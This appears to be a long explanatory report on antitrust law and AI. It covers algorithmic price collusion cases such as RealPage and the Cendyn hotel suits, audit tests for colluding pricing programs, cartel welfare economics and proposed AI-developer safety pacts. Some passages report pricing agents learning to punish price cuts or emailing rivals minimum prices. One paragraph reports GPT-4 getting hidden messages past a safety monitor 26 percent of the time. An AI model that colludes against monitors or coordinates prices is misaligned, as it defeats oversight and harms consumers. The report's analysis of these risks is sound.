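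### Why high prices are not enough

In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers argued that regional phone companies must have conspired, because none had entered the others' territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out. Since then, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' documents. This is a serious obstacle in software cases, where those documents may be the only record of how the program sets prices.

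Plaintiffs rarely have a recording of rivals agreeing, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. They must show parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and additional facts called plus factors. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three kinds of plus factor: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances exchanged between rivals.

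The Third Circuit acknowledges that motive and apparent self-sacrifice may prove little in a market with few sellers, where tacit collusion can produce both without any agreement. That makes signs of contact between the firms especially important.

### People agree and software carries it out

In the easiest cases, software only carries out a deal that people have already made. David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing prices with other sellers. He and the others had agreed on prices and then programmed their pricing software to follow the agreement. The software made the cartel easier to run, but prosecutors could still prove a conventional agreement.

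Agents like those in the vending-machine experiments, which proposed minimum prices to each other by email, would be harder to classify. Prosecutors look for evidence like those emails, but courts have not settled whether two companies have a "meeting of minds" when only their programs have negotiated. Companies are normally liable when their employees fix prices, and a prosecutor could argue that they should also be liable when their software does.

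### Rivals that give one vendor their data

Competitors can also coordinate through a company they all deal with. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, in which the shared company is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate vertical agreements between the shared company and each competitor.

Competitors can form a rim without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demand. The Supreme Court allowed an inference of conspiracy because the distributors knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. A software vendor could play the same role as the cinema chain by telling landlords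 that the product works best if their competitors use it too.

RealPage, the rent-software company, became the best-known test of this idea. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that landlords were using RealPage's software to help set rents, in ways that legal experts said could result in cartel-like behaviour. Tenants sued. The Justice Department also sued in August 2024, and added six large landlords to its case in January 2025. It alleged that the software used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors and had features that limited rent decreases. It also alleged that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

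RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) allows some uses of private data from other owners' buildings but not others.

| Use of other owners' private data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recommending current rents | Prohibited, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack data |
| Training the software | Data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
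| Training on rent data | Only to predict whether tenants will renew after a rent offer |
| Estimating the effect of location | Nothing narrower than a whole state |

Under the exception, RealPage may use data from a building in a different metropolitan area for a new building until the new building has two years of its own data. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one area, or give them the same artificial demand curve. The rule on demand curves addresses the risk that two buildings relying on the same estimate of demand could raise rents together even without sharing any data.

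Other terms change the product's design. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting or make it harder to refuse. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years and can inspect the code and training records. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

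RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). It told customers that the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned", so the terms may have required little further change. In the renters' separate class action, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is about a quarter of what Calder-Wang and Kim estimate coordination cost renters in one year.

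The government's settlement with RealPage is now in force. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval on May 19, 2026. In a July filing in its case against the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) referred to the RealPage judgment as entered. North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval, according to WSOC-TV. Neither settlement decided whether RealPage had broken the law, so other courts cannot treat them as precedent.

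### Rivals that buy the same software

Two cases about hotel software from the same vendor, Cendyn, show how much depends on what happens to the data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused Las Vegas hotels of using the software to inflate room rates. They argued that the hotels had conspired with each other, which would be illegal per se, and that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade under the rule of reason (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025).

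A trial court in Nevada rejected both theories. The guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered only the licences. In August 2025 it held that they did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. A hotel that bought the software could still set its own rates, and a better pricing tool does not become illegal just because competitors buy it too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

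Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar case that guests had brought against Atlantic City casino-hotels. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously gave Cendyn private data on prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors did the same and that the software used everyone's data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommended rates and that staff needed special permission to override one.

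The trial court had dismissed the Atlantic City case because it thought the guests never alleged that the software combined the hotels' data. The Third Circuit read the complaint differently, relying on a passage alleging that the software processed each hotel's data "along with" similar data from competitors (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also thought it unfair to expect guests to explain how secret software worked before they could see any documents.

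Lawyers disagree about how much the appeals courts conflict. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes a split, while Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the ruling potentially creates one. The more cautious description is better because the Ninth Circuit decided whether separate licences restrained trade, while the Third Circuit decided whether the hotels had plausibly agreed with each other. A court could accept both rulings and conclude that rivals may buy the same software but may not knowingly use it to pool their private data and align their prices.

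The Third Circuit had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, and its reasoning about the hotels' motives is open to challenge. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. The court reasoned that each hotel should have cut its rates, because casinos want full hotels whose guests will gamble, and it could think of no explanation other than collusion.

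Other explanations are possible. Software that responds better to demand can also raise both prices and vacancies in a recovery, as it did for Calder-Wang and Kim's landlords. Rooms also grew from about 11 percent of the casino industry's revenue in 2017 to 19 percent in 2019, according to figures in the court's footnotes. Unless that reflects a change in accounting, each hotel may have had its own reason to care more about room rates. These explanations may matter more when the guests have to prove their case.

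### Agents that learn alone

Suppose two shops with no shared vendor or private data each write a pricing program, and the programs learn to punish each other's price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. The shops' conduct probably falls outside Section 1, because their prices would be parallel but a court would have no exchange of assurances from which to infer an agreement. Separately adopting similar pricing tools is also not enough to violate Section 1, as Baker McKenzie (2025) notes in its account of *Gibson*.

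The RealPage settlement would not prevent this outcome either. It limits the software's use of private data but still allows it to use advertised rents, and the simulated programs needed only advertised prices.

Shop owners might still be liable if, for example, two of them told each other that they were installing programs to avoid price wars. A court could treat that as an agreement. But an owner who independently chooses a program because it tends to keep prices high has made no such agreement.

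The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to stop "unfair methods of competition", even without an agreement. In the 1980s it used this power against pricing practices that makers of petrol additives had adopted independently, but an appeals court overturned its order. The court wanted evidence that the firms had anticompetitive intent or lacked a legitimate business reason for the practices. A firm that tells its program only to maximise profit could argue that it had a legitimate reason and no anticompetitive intent.

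### New laws in California and New York

California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, even without a conspiracy.

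An earlier draft of California's law would have banned algorithms that use competitors' private data, but legislators dropped that provision, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The final definition also covers public data, so a tool that uses data from rivals' websites counts as "common" if two companies use it. Using such a tool is still legal unless there is a conspiracy or coercion. The law doesn't cover a program that only one company uses, even if the program learns to collude.

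AB 325's largest effect may be procedural. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that plaintiffs alleging a conspiracy under California's antitrust law no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach discovery, where plaintiffs can see how the software works. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

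New York's law is stricter but applies only to rented homes. It took effect in December 2025 and covers software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations as having made an illegal agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with each other. It does not exempt software that uses only public information. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment.

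### Concerted practices in the European Union

EU competition law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye prices, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. This broader prohibition can make indirect contact through software easier to punish than under US law.

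In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system sent a message to the Lithuanian travel agencies using it, announcing that the system would cap discounts at 3 percent. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even if they never replied to it or spoke to each other. They could rebut the presumption by, for instance, publicly objecting, reporting the message to the authorities or regularly giving larger discounts. But a court could not assume that an agency had read the message merely because the administrator had sent it.

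Programs that learn on their own would probably escape EU law too, because firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals' behaviour as long as they have no direct or indirect contact aimed at influencing it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies remain responsible for their pricing algorithms, as they are for employees under their control. A company therefore cannot blame its software for a concerted practice, but someone still has to show that the practice existed.

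### Testing what the program does

Harrington proposes prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Courts look for communication partly because they cannot observe whether a manager plans to punish a rival's price cut. A program's strategy is in its code, so an investigator could read the code or test how the program responds to different prices. Researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets, identify features common among colluding programs and rare among competing ones, and recommend which features to ban.

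This would also answer Breyer's objection that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors. A programmer can remove rivals' past prices from a program's input, even though an owner may be unable to forget them.

Finding a feature that separates collusion from competition is difficult, as the market in Calvano and colleagues' experiments shows. When one program cut its price from $1.78 to $1.60, the other dropped to about $1.55. This could be punishment, but under the market's demand formula, a seller interested only in that day's profit would respond similarly, by charging about $1.53. One price cut is therefore not enough to tell the two apart. A short-sighted seller would answer a cut to $1.74 with about $1.59 and a cut to $1.43 with about $1.46, whereas the programs dropped to about $1.55 in both cases. An investigator would have to try many prices, and even then some colluding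 programs might respond in ways that look competitive.

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose a different test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They would audit a seller's sales data, not its code, for the no-swap-regret condition that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied. A seller passes if, over a long period, it could have gained almost nothing by replacing any of its prices with another while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that kept charging $1.78 while its rival also charged $1.78 would fail, because charging $1.60 would have earned it about 10 percent more each time.

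The auditor would not need to know whether the program had learned to punish price cuts or had failed to find a better price. Asker and colleagues' programs, which got stuck at high prices, would also fail the audit. This would help protect buyers, but it would penalise a firm for pricing badly, which antitrust law does not normally do. The seller also needs records of what other prices would have earned, so it may have to try prices it does not want to charge.

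Another problem is that a price that is too high for a seller with low costs may be competitive for one with high costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller whose real cost is $1 could make a price of $1.78 look competitive by claiming a cost of about $1.35. Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang acknowledge this weakness in later work and suggest that courts use the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable.

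The audit can also fail the wrong seller. The slow seller charged about $0.46 because it knew its fast rival would respond with about $0.42. It fails the audit because, against a fixed price of $0.42, it would have earned slightly more by charging $0.41. The fast seller passes, even though its ability to react raised both prices. Regulators would also have to audit every seller in the market, because a seller that passes can still have rivals that charge high prices.

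Either test would need new legislation or a much broader reading of existing law. Regulators would have to repeat the test because a program can keep learning after it passes. A language model may also price differently when its owner changes a sentence in its instructions. RealPage's monitor already has access to the company's code, but the judgment does not require anyone to test whether software that uses only advertised rents learns to stop undercutting them.

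## What makes an agreement among rivals harmful or beneficial?

Antitrust courts mainly ask whether rivals agreed and whether competition suffered. But an agreement that weakens competition does not necessarily leave the public worse off, because it can also reduce sales of a dangerous product. A simple market model can be used to calculate how dangerous a product must be before a cartel does more good than harm.

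### When a cartel beats competition

Suppose many sellers offer the same product, which costs $20 a unit to make. To sell a total of Q units a day, they have to charge 100 − Q dollars a unit. Competition pushes the price down to $20, and buyers take 80 units a day. The buyer who values the product most would have paid almost $100, and the one who values it least would have paid about $20, so buyers gain an average of $40 a unit, or $3,200 a day. Sellers make no profit, so the total surplus (what the product is worth to buyers minus what it costs to make) is also $3,200 a day.

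A cartel that sells Q units earns (80 − Q) × Q, which is highest at 40 units and a price of $60. Sellers then earn $1,600 and buyers gain $800, so total surplus falls to $2,400. The lost $800 is what buyers would have gained from the 40 units that are no longer sold.

Now suppose each unit does e dollars of harm to outsiders, people who neither make nor buy it. Society gets 3,200 − 80e dollars from competition and 2,400 − 40e from the cartel. The two are equal when e is 20, and the cartel is better when e is higher. The threshold is $20 because the units the cartel withholds would have been worth an average of $20 more to buyers than they cost to produce.

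Ideally, sellers would make a unit only if some buyer values it at more than its cost plus its harm, so they would make 80 − e units.

| Harm per unit | Competition (80 units) | Cartel (40 units) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $3,200 (80 units) |
| $10 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $2,450 (70 units) |
| $20 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,800 (60 units) |
| $40 | $0 | $800 | $800 (40 units) |
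| $60 | −$1,600 | $0 | $200 (20 units) |

The cartel sells 40 units however harmful the product is, so it gets the quantity right only if e is 40. Its members also earn $1,600 in every row. They would want the restriction even if the product were harmless, so their support for it is evidence neither that the public needs it nor that they are lying about the danger.

In practice nobody knows e exactly, especially for rare disasters, where e is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. If a unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $30,000 of damage, e is 30 and the cartel is better. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, e is 15 and competition is better. The sellers usually know the most about that probability. A cartel profits if the public overestimates it, while a competing seller is tempted to understate the danger.

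### The same cut without the cartel profit

A government tax of $40 a unit would raise sellers' costs to $60. Competition would bring the price to $60, and buyers would take 40 units, as under the cartel. But the $1,600 would go to the government, which could spend it on the public or return it to buyers. The government can also match the tax to the harm. When e is 20, a $20 tax leads to the ideal 60 units, while a cartel would still sell only 40.

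A legal limit of 40 units works too, but who gets the $1,600 depends on how the government hands out permits. The government collects the money if it auctions them, but if it gives them to the existing sellers for free, the price still rises to $60 and the sellers legally keep the cartel profit. A company that asks for regulation is therefore not necessarily offering to earn less.

Sometimes neither a tax nor a limit is available. Legislators may be deadlocked, the danger may arrive before they can act, or the harm may come from several countries, beyond any one government's control. The choice is then between competition and an agreement, and the $20 threshold applies. Even so, the agreement that sellers prefer is rarely the best one. When e is 20, an agreement to sell 60 units would be worth $200 more to society than either competition or the full cartel. Sellers who lobbied against a tax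 also have a weak case for claiming that its absence forces them to make an agreement.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Dafoe and colleagues (2020), who want to make AI systems better at cooperating, point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that cooperation benefits those who cooperate but can harm anyone they leave out. Criminals, for instance, use reputation systems on hidden websites to trade with strangers. Cooperation can also destroy useful competition. If students share answers in an exam, the exam no longer shows who knows the subject.

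Dafoe and colleagues add that the skills needed for cooperation also help with coercion. An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The two uses are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on punishment, as under Friedman's rule.

They nonetheless propose that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall, because such improvements directly benefit the cooperators, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and larger cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones. The cartel shows why "widely shared" matters. Its members gain $1,600 and buyers lose $2,400, so the harm to those left out exceeds the direct benefit. If buyers and outsiders could bargain with the sellers at no cost, the whole group would do best to agree on 80 − e units and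 divide the gains. An agreement among four AI companies also leaves out nearly everyone it affects.

Later work also considers outsiders, but it shows how easily a definition can leave them out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" to mean an outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, where the agents' interests are partly opposed. If only the two booksellers count as agents, their price competition is a conflict by this definition, and price fixing resolves it. The report avoids that conclusion by treating collusion, defined as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, as a separate problem.

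It also describes collusion outside markets. Several methods for keeping AI safe have one system check another, but these methods fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on the check. In one experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. Such cooperation harms people who have no part in it, even though it doesn't raise prices.

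### Six questions about an agreement

The market example suggests six questions to ask about any agreement among rivals:

1. What does it restrict?
2. Who gains, and who pays?
3. Would it pay the firms even if there were no danger?
4. Would a milder measure reduce the danger as much?
5. Who decides when it applies, and who checks that firms comply?
6. Is it public, and does it end?

An agreement that reduces the danger usually does better than one that restricts sales. Suppose testing each unit costs $10 and removes all of the harm. If every seller tests, the price is $30, buyers take 70 units, and total surplus is $2,450. That is more than the cartel achieves at any level of harm, and more than untested competition achieves once e is above about $9.40. Competing sellers make no extra profit from testing, so they would have no reason to agree to it if the product were harmless.

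A restriction can be good even if it would be profitable without any danger. When e is 40, the cartel's cut is exactly right, and its members still profit. The answer to the third question determines how far the public can rely on the firms' own claims of danger. If the firms would profit whether or not the danger is real, the public needs evidence of it from someone else.

Adding up gains and losses can hide who is worse off. When e is 30, replacing competition with the cartel benefits society by $400 overall, but buyers lose $2,400 while sellers gain $1,600 and outsiders gain $1,200. Whether buyers should pay sellers for other people's safety is a question of fairness that we can't settle by calculating the total. Firms outside the agreement may also lose, for instance if the leading companies write a safety standard that only they can afford to meet.

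Good verification doesn't by itself show that an agreement is beneficial, since a cartel also lasts longer when its members can check on each other. It matters who does the checking and what they measure. An outside laboratory that tests whether a product is dangerous gives the public information about its safety, but an accountant who confirms that each firm has kept its sales down doesn't show whether the restriction is needed.

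Openness doesn't make an agreement harmless either, because a price of $60 costs buyers just as much if the cartel announces it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers suing four AI developers allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". But openness lets outsiders challenge the evidence for a restriction, and an end date forces firms to produce that evidence again. The end date matters because a restriction that helps when e is 30 does harm once better safety research lowers e to 15.

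### Necessity and the ancillary restraints doctrine

Judges have asked whether restrictions are necessary since the early years of the Sherman Act. In *Addyston Pipe* (1898), a group of pipe makers had divided up their markets and rigged bids. Judge William Howard Taft wrote that courts could enforce a restraint of trade only if it was "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" and necessary to protect what a party had legitimately gained from it. A standard example is a baker who sells her shop and promises not to open another across the street, since few people would buy the shop without that promise. The pipe makers had no such contract. Rooney (2021) notes that the judge and scholar Robert Bork later called the two kinds of restraint "naked" and "ancillary".

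*Chapter IV Joint Ventures*, from a legal reference work, takes the modern test from *Snow v. Align Technology*, a case about two suppliers of dental aligners. A restraint must be subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and reasonably necessary to achieve that transaction's benefit to competition. Courts generally judge a restraint that passes under the rule of reason, and may condemn one that fails as per se illegal. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that the doctrine applies to limits a joint venture places on activities outside the venture, and refused to treat the prices a genuine joint venture charges for its own products as price fixing.

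Judges and enforcers still disagree about how easily a defendant can use the ancillary restraints defence. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), an appeals court revived a challenge to a clause that had stopped McDonald's restaurants from hiring each other's workers. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) and the Federal Trade Commission had told the court that the trial judge misapplied the doctrine. In a law review note, Sweat argues that the ruling directly contradicts a decision courts had followed for decades. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia want a strict reading, under which a restraint is not ancillary just because it accompanies or facilitates a lawful arrangement.

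Suppose two AI developers set up a laboratory to test each other's models. A promise not to copy what they see there would probably be ancillary, because neither would hand over a model without it, but a promise to keep subscription prices steady would not be. If a test takes two weeks, a promise not to release each model until its test is done is arguably necessary, because the test is less useful if the model is already on sale. A year-long halt to all new models would be hard to describe as subordinate to the testing, because it would be the main purpose of the agreement.

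Courts applying the doctrine therefore ask a version of the fourth question, but they don't ask how large the harm to outsiders is. As in the engineers' case, they count only benefits to competition. In the market example, they would compare the cartel with competition as if e were zero.

One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) defends that limit. The expert argues that if agencies could let safety benefits offset harm to competition, they would be making judgements beyond their expertise, and could go on to consider other social and economic goals. This is a good reason for courts not to estimate e, but it doesn't show that e is small, and it leaves the estimate to legislators or regulators who may not make one.

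### Five cases

The six questions separate cases that look alike if one asks only whether firms cooperated.

| | Learned high prices | Pooled rent data | Shared warnings of model flaws | Joint release delay | Ceiling on safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Price competition | Independent pricing | Nothing | New products | Safety work |
| Who pays | Buyers | Renters | Mainly the firm that reports | People who wait | The public |
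| Profitable without danger? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Possibly | Yes |
| Milder measure | None needed | Older or public data | Leave out commercial plans | Delay only models that fail a test | None needed |
| Who decides and checks | The programs | The software vendor | The firm that finds the flaw | Depends on the design | The firms |
| Public and temporary? | No | No | Often public | Depends on the design | Unlikely |

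Learned high prices do badly on every question, although they are probably the hardest of the five to prosecute, because no one agreed to anything. They can benefit outsiders by reducing the use of a harmful product, but only by accident. When German petrol stations' margins rose, drivers may have burned slightly less fuel, but a fuel tax would achieve that without giving the money to the stations.

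Pooled rent data is harder to judge because landlords who used the software filled more apartments in a recession. That benefit doesn't obviously require competitors' current private rents, and the RealPage settlement lets the company keep selling software that uses older data. The attorneys general warn against treating old or combined data as automatically safe, and want courts to consider the market, the kind of information and its effects. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

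AI developers also exchange private information when they warn each other about flaws in their models. A rent figure helps a landlord decide how much to charge, whereas a warning that a certain trick makes a model help with a cyberattack helps a developer fix its own model. The company that sends the warning gives up an advantage. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) includes such incident sharing among the ways competitors could make AI safer. It notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly for fear of regulators.

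A warning about a flaw is more dangerous to competition if it reveals when an unreleased model will launch or what it can do. One check is whether the sender would give the same warning to a small rival outside the group. Publishing the warning is not always wise, because attackers could use the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

A joint release delay is the hardest case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Within nine hours, the heads of the other three largest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the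 brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

If the danger is as great as Amodei fears, outsiders could gain far more from a delay than users lose. But a delay would hurt people who need better models, and their losses would not be only financial. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A delay might also be profitable for developers even if their models posed no danger. They could save money on the race for better models while still selling the old ones, and the leading company would have less reason to worry about being overtaken. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". That makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it also makes their acceptance weak evidence of danger. Stan notes that the lawsuit's complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs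 don't need to, because a slowdown can leave subscribers worse off even if every executive is sincere.

The obvious milder measure is for one company to slow down alone, which the plaintiffs accept. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) argues that this would accomplish little, since rivals would carry on. Developers could also make a narrower agreement to have outside evaluators test each model and to hold back only those that fail. Amodei's plan includes evaluators with access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this part without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises and help show whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a delay. A fixed delay for every model, chosen by the companies, would do much worse on the last three questions.

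Developers could also agree to cap their spending on safety, much as the US government accused carmakers in 1969 of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. This would be the most harmful of the five if the danger is large, yet it could meet a standard based only on price and output. In the earlier example, a product causes $30 of harm, which a $10 test removes. If every seller tests because customers would shun one that did less than its rivals, the sellers could all agree to stop without any of them looking worse than the others. The price would fall from $30 to $20, and buyers would gain $750 while outsiders lost $2,400.

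Competition in that market passes the whole saving on to buyers, but firms with some market power would keep part of it, which gives them a reason to make the agreement. "Coordination on safety" can refer either to a shared minimum, which leaves each company free to do more, or to a ceiling, which stops the most careful company from doing so.

### Should firms judge the public interest at all?

Some critics object to any such agreement because it lets AI companies decide how much danger the public should accept. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. An article in ProMarket compares an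 alliance of AI companies to the Avengers, a private group that protects civilisation without government oversight, though the companies would be protecting it from a risk they created themselves. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts says the major developers have already shown they lack the right incentives, and prefers regulation in advance.

US officials have been sceptical for a related reason. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. There is some logic to the suspicion, since companies would not need an agreement to delay dangerous models if a law already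 required them to. But they may reasonably want both if the law will take years and the danger may come sooner.

The EU's top antitrust enforcer has suggested that competition makes AI safer, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That can be true when customers can see which product is safer and will pay for it. A business may well choose the AI agent least likely to delete its files. But it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone else build a weapon, which is the kind of harm e stands for.

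The critics are right that firms should not set the restriction themselves, because a cartel would choose 40 units whether the product was deadly or harmless. Their argument is weaker against letting firms supply evidence. Developers see failures in their own models first, and a regulator that can't learn about those failures can't set a sensible limit. Keeping companies apart still leaves them deciding how much risk outsiders will bear, because each company makes that decision when it releases a model, under pressure from its rivals. A public authority could do better than the companies acting together or alone, if it has the information and the power to act. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was proposing principles for legislation.

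## What happened when rivals agreed on safety or pollution?

Rivals in other industries have cooperated with the stated aim of cleaner air, energy saving or animal welfare, and competition authorities have had to decide which of their agreements to allow. The companies could cite a public purpose in all five cases below, including the two that ended in a court order or a fine, so the purpose alone was a poor guide to which agreements to allow. A more useful test is whether an agreement set a minimum standard that companies could exceed or a maximum that they could not.

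### American carmakers and smog

In the 1960s the US government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices for cleaning exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold the devices back. Time reported that the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" the technology from as early as 1953.

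The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution-control devices. Sharing patents spreads a good invention quickly, but it also keeps the inventor from gaining a lead over its rivals. The government alleged that the companies had also agreed to install new devices on the same date. Customers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people. An agreement on timing would therefore have removed a carmaker's main reason to hurry, which was the risk that a rival would produce a better device and regulators would then require it of everyone.

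No court decided whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounts in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and that the companies refused any settlement that admitted liability. The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. It barred them from sharing confidential information on emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

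Nobody established how much cleaner the air would have been otherwise. States and cities that brought their own suits conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to a 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. There is still some evidence of delay. The carmakers had said they needed until the 1967 models to fit pollution-control devices. In 1964 California approved four devices made by outside companies, which triggered a legal duty to fit such devices to 1966 models, and the carmakers met that date.

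The states also wanted the carmakers to fit devices to cars already on the road. An appeals court dismissed their case in 1976 because the states accepted that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest (1976). Legislation did far more than the lawsuits to clean the air. The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent, and most 1975 models had catalytic converters.

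The court replaced the decree with a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) that lasted five more years. It still prohibited agreements to delay or limit pollution devices but expressly allowed joint research. Carmakers could also send regulators a joint statement, as long as they didn't promise each other to withhold individual ones, so any company could still tell a regulator that it could do better than the rest.

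### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Forty years later, engineers from the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, were meeting regularly to develop a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. It sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car use more fluid between refills and so pollute less, but it takes up boot space. In July 2021 the European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had also coordinated the size of the tanks and the distance a car could go between refills.

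The Commission concluded that the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. *Uncharted legal territory* (Hornkohl and Jorna, 2021) explains that this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission classed the conduct as an infringement "by object", meaning conduct so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove any effect. It dropped a similar charge about petrol filters for lack of evidence.

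The decision is weak evidence of how much dirtier the air became, because the Commission did not determine whether the cars met emission standards, and BMW maintains in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were well above the agreed size.

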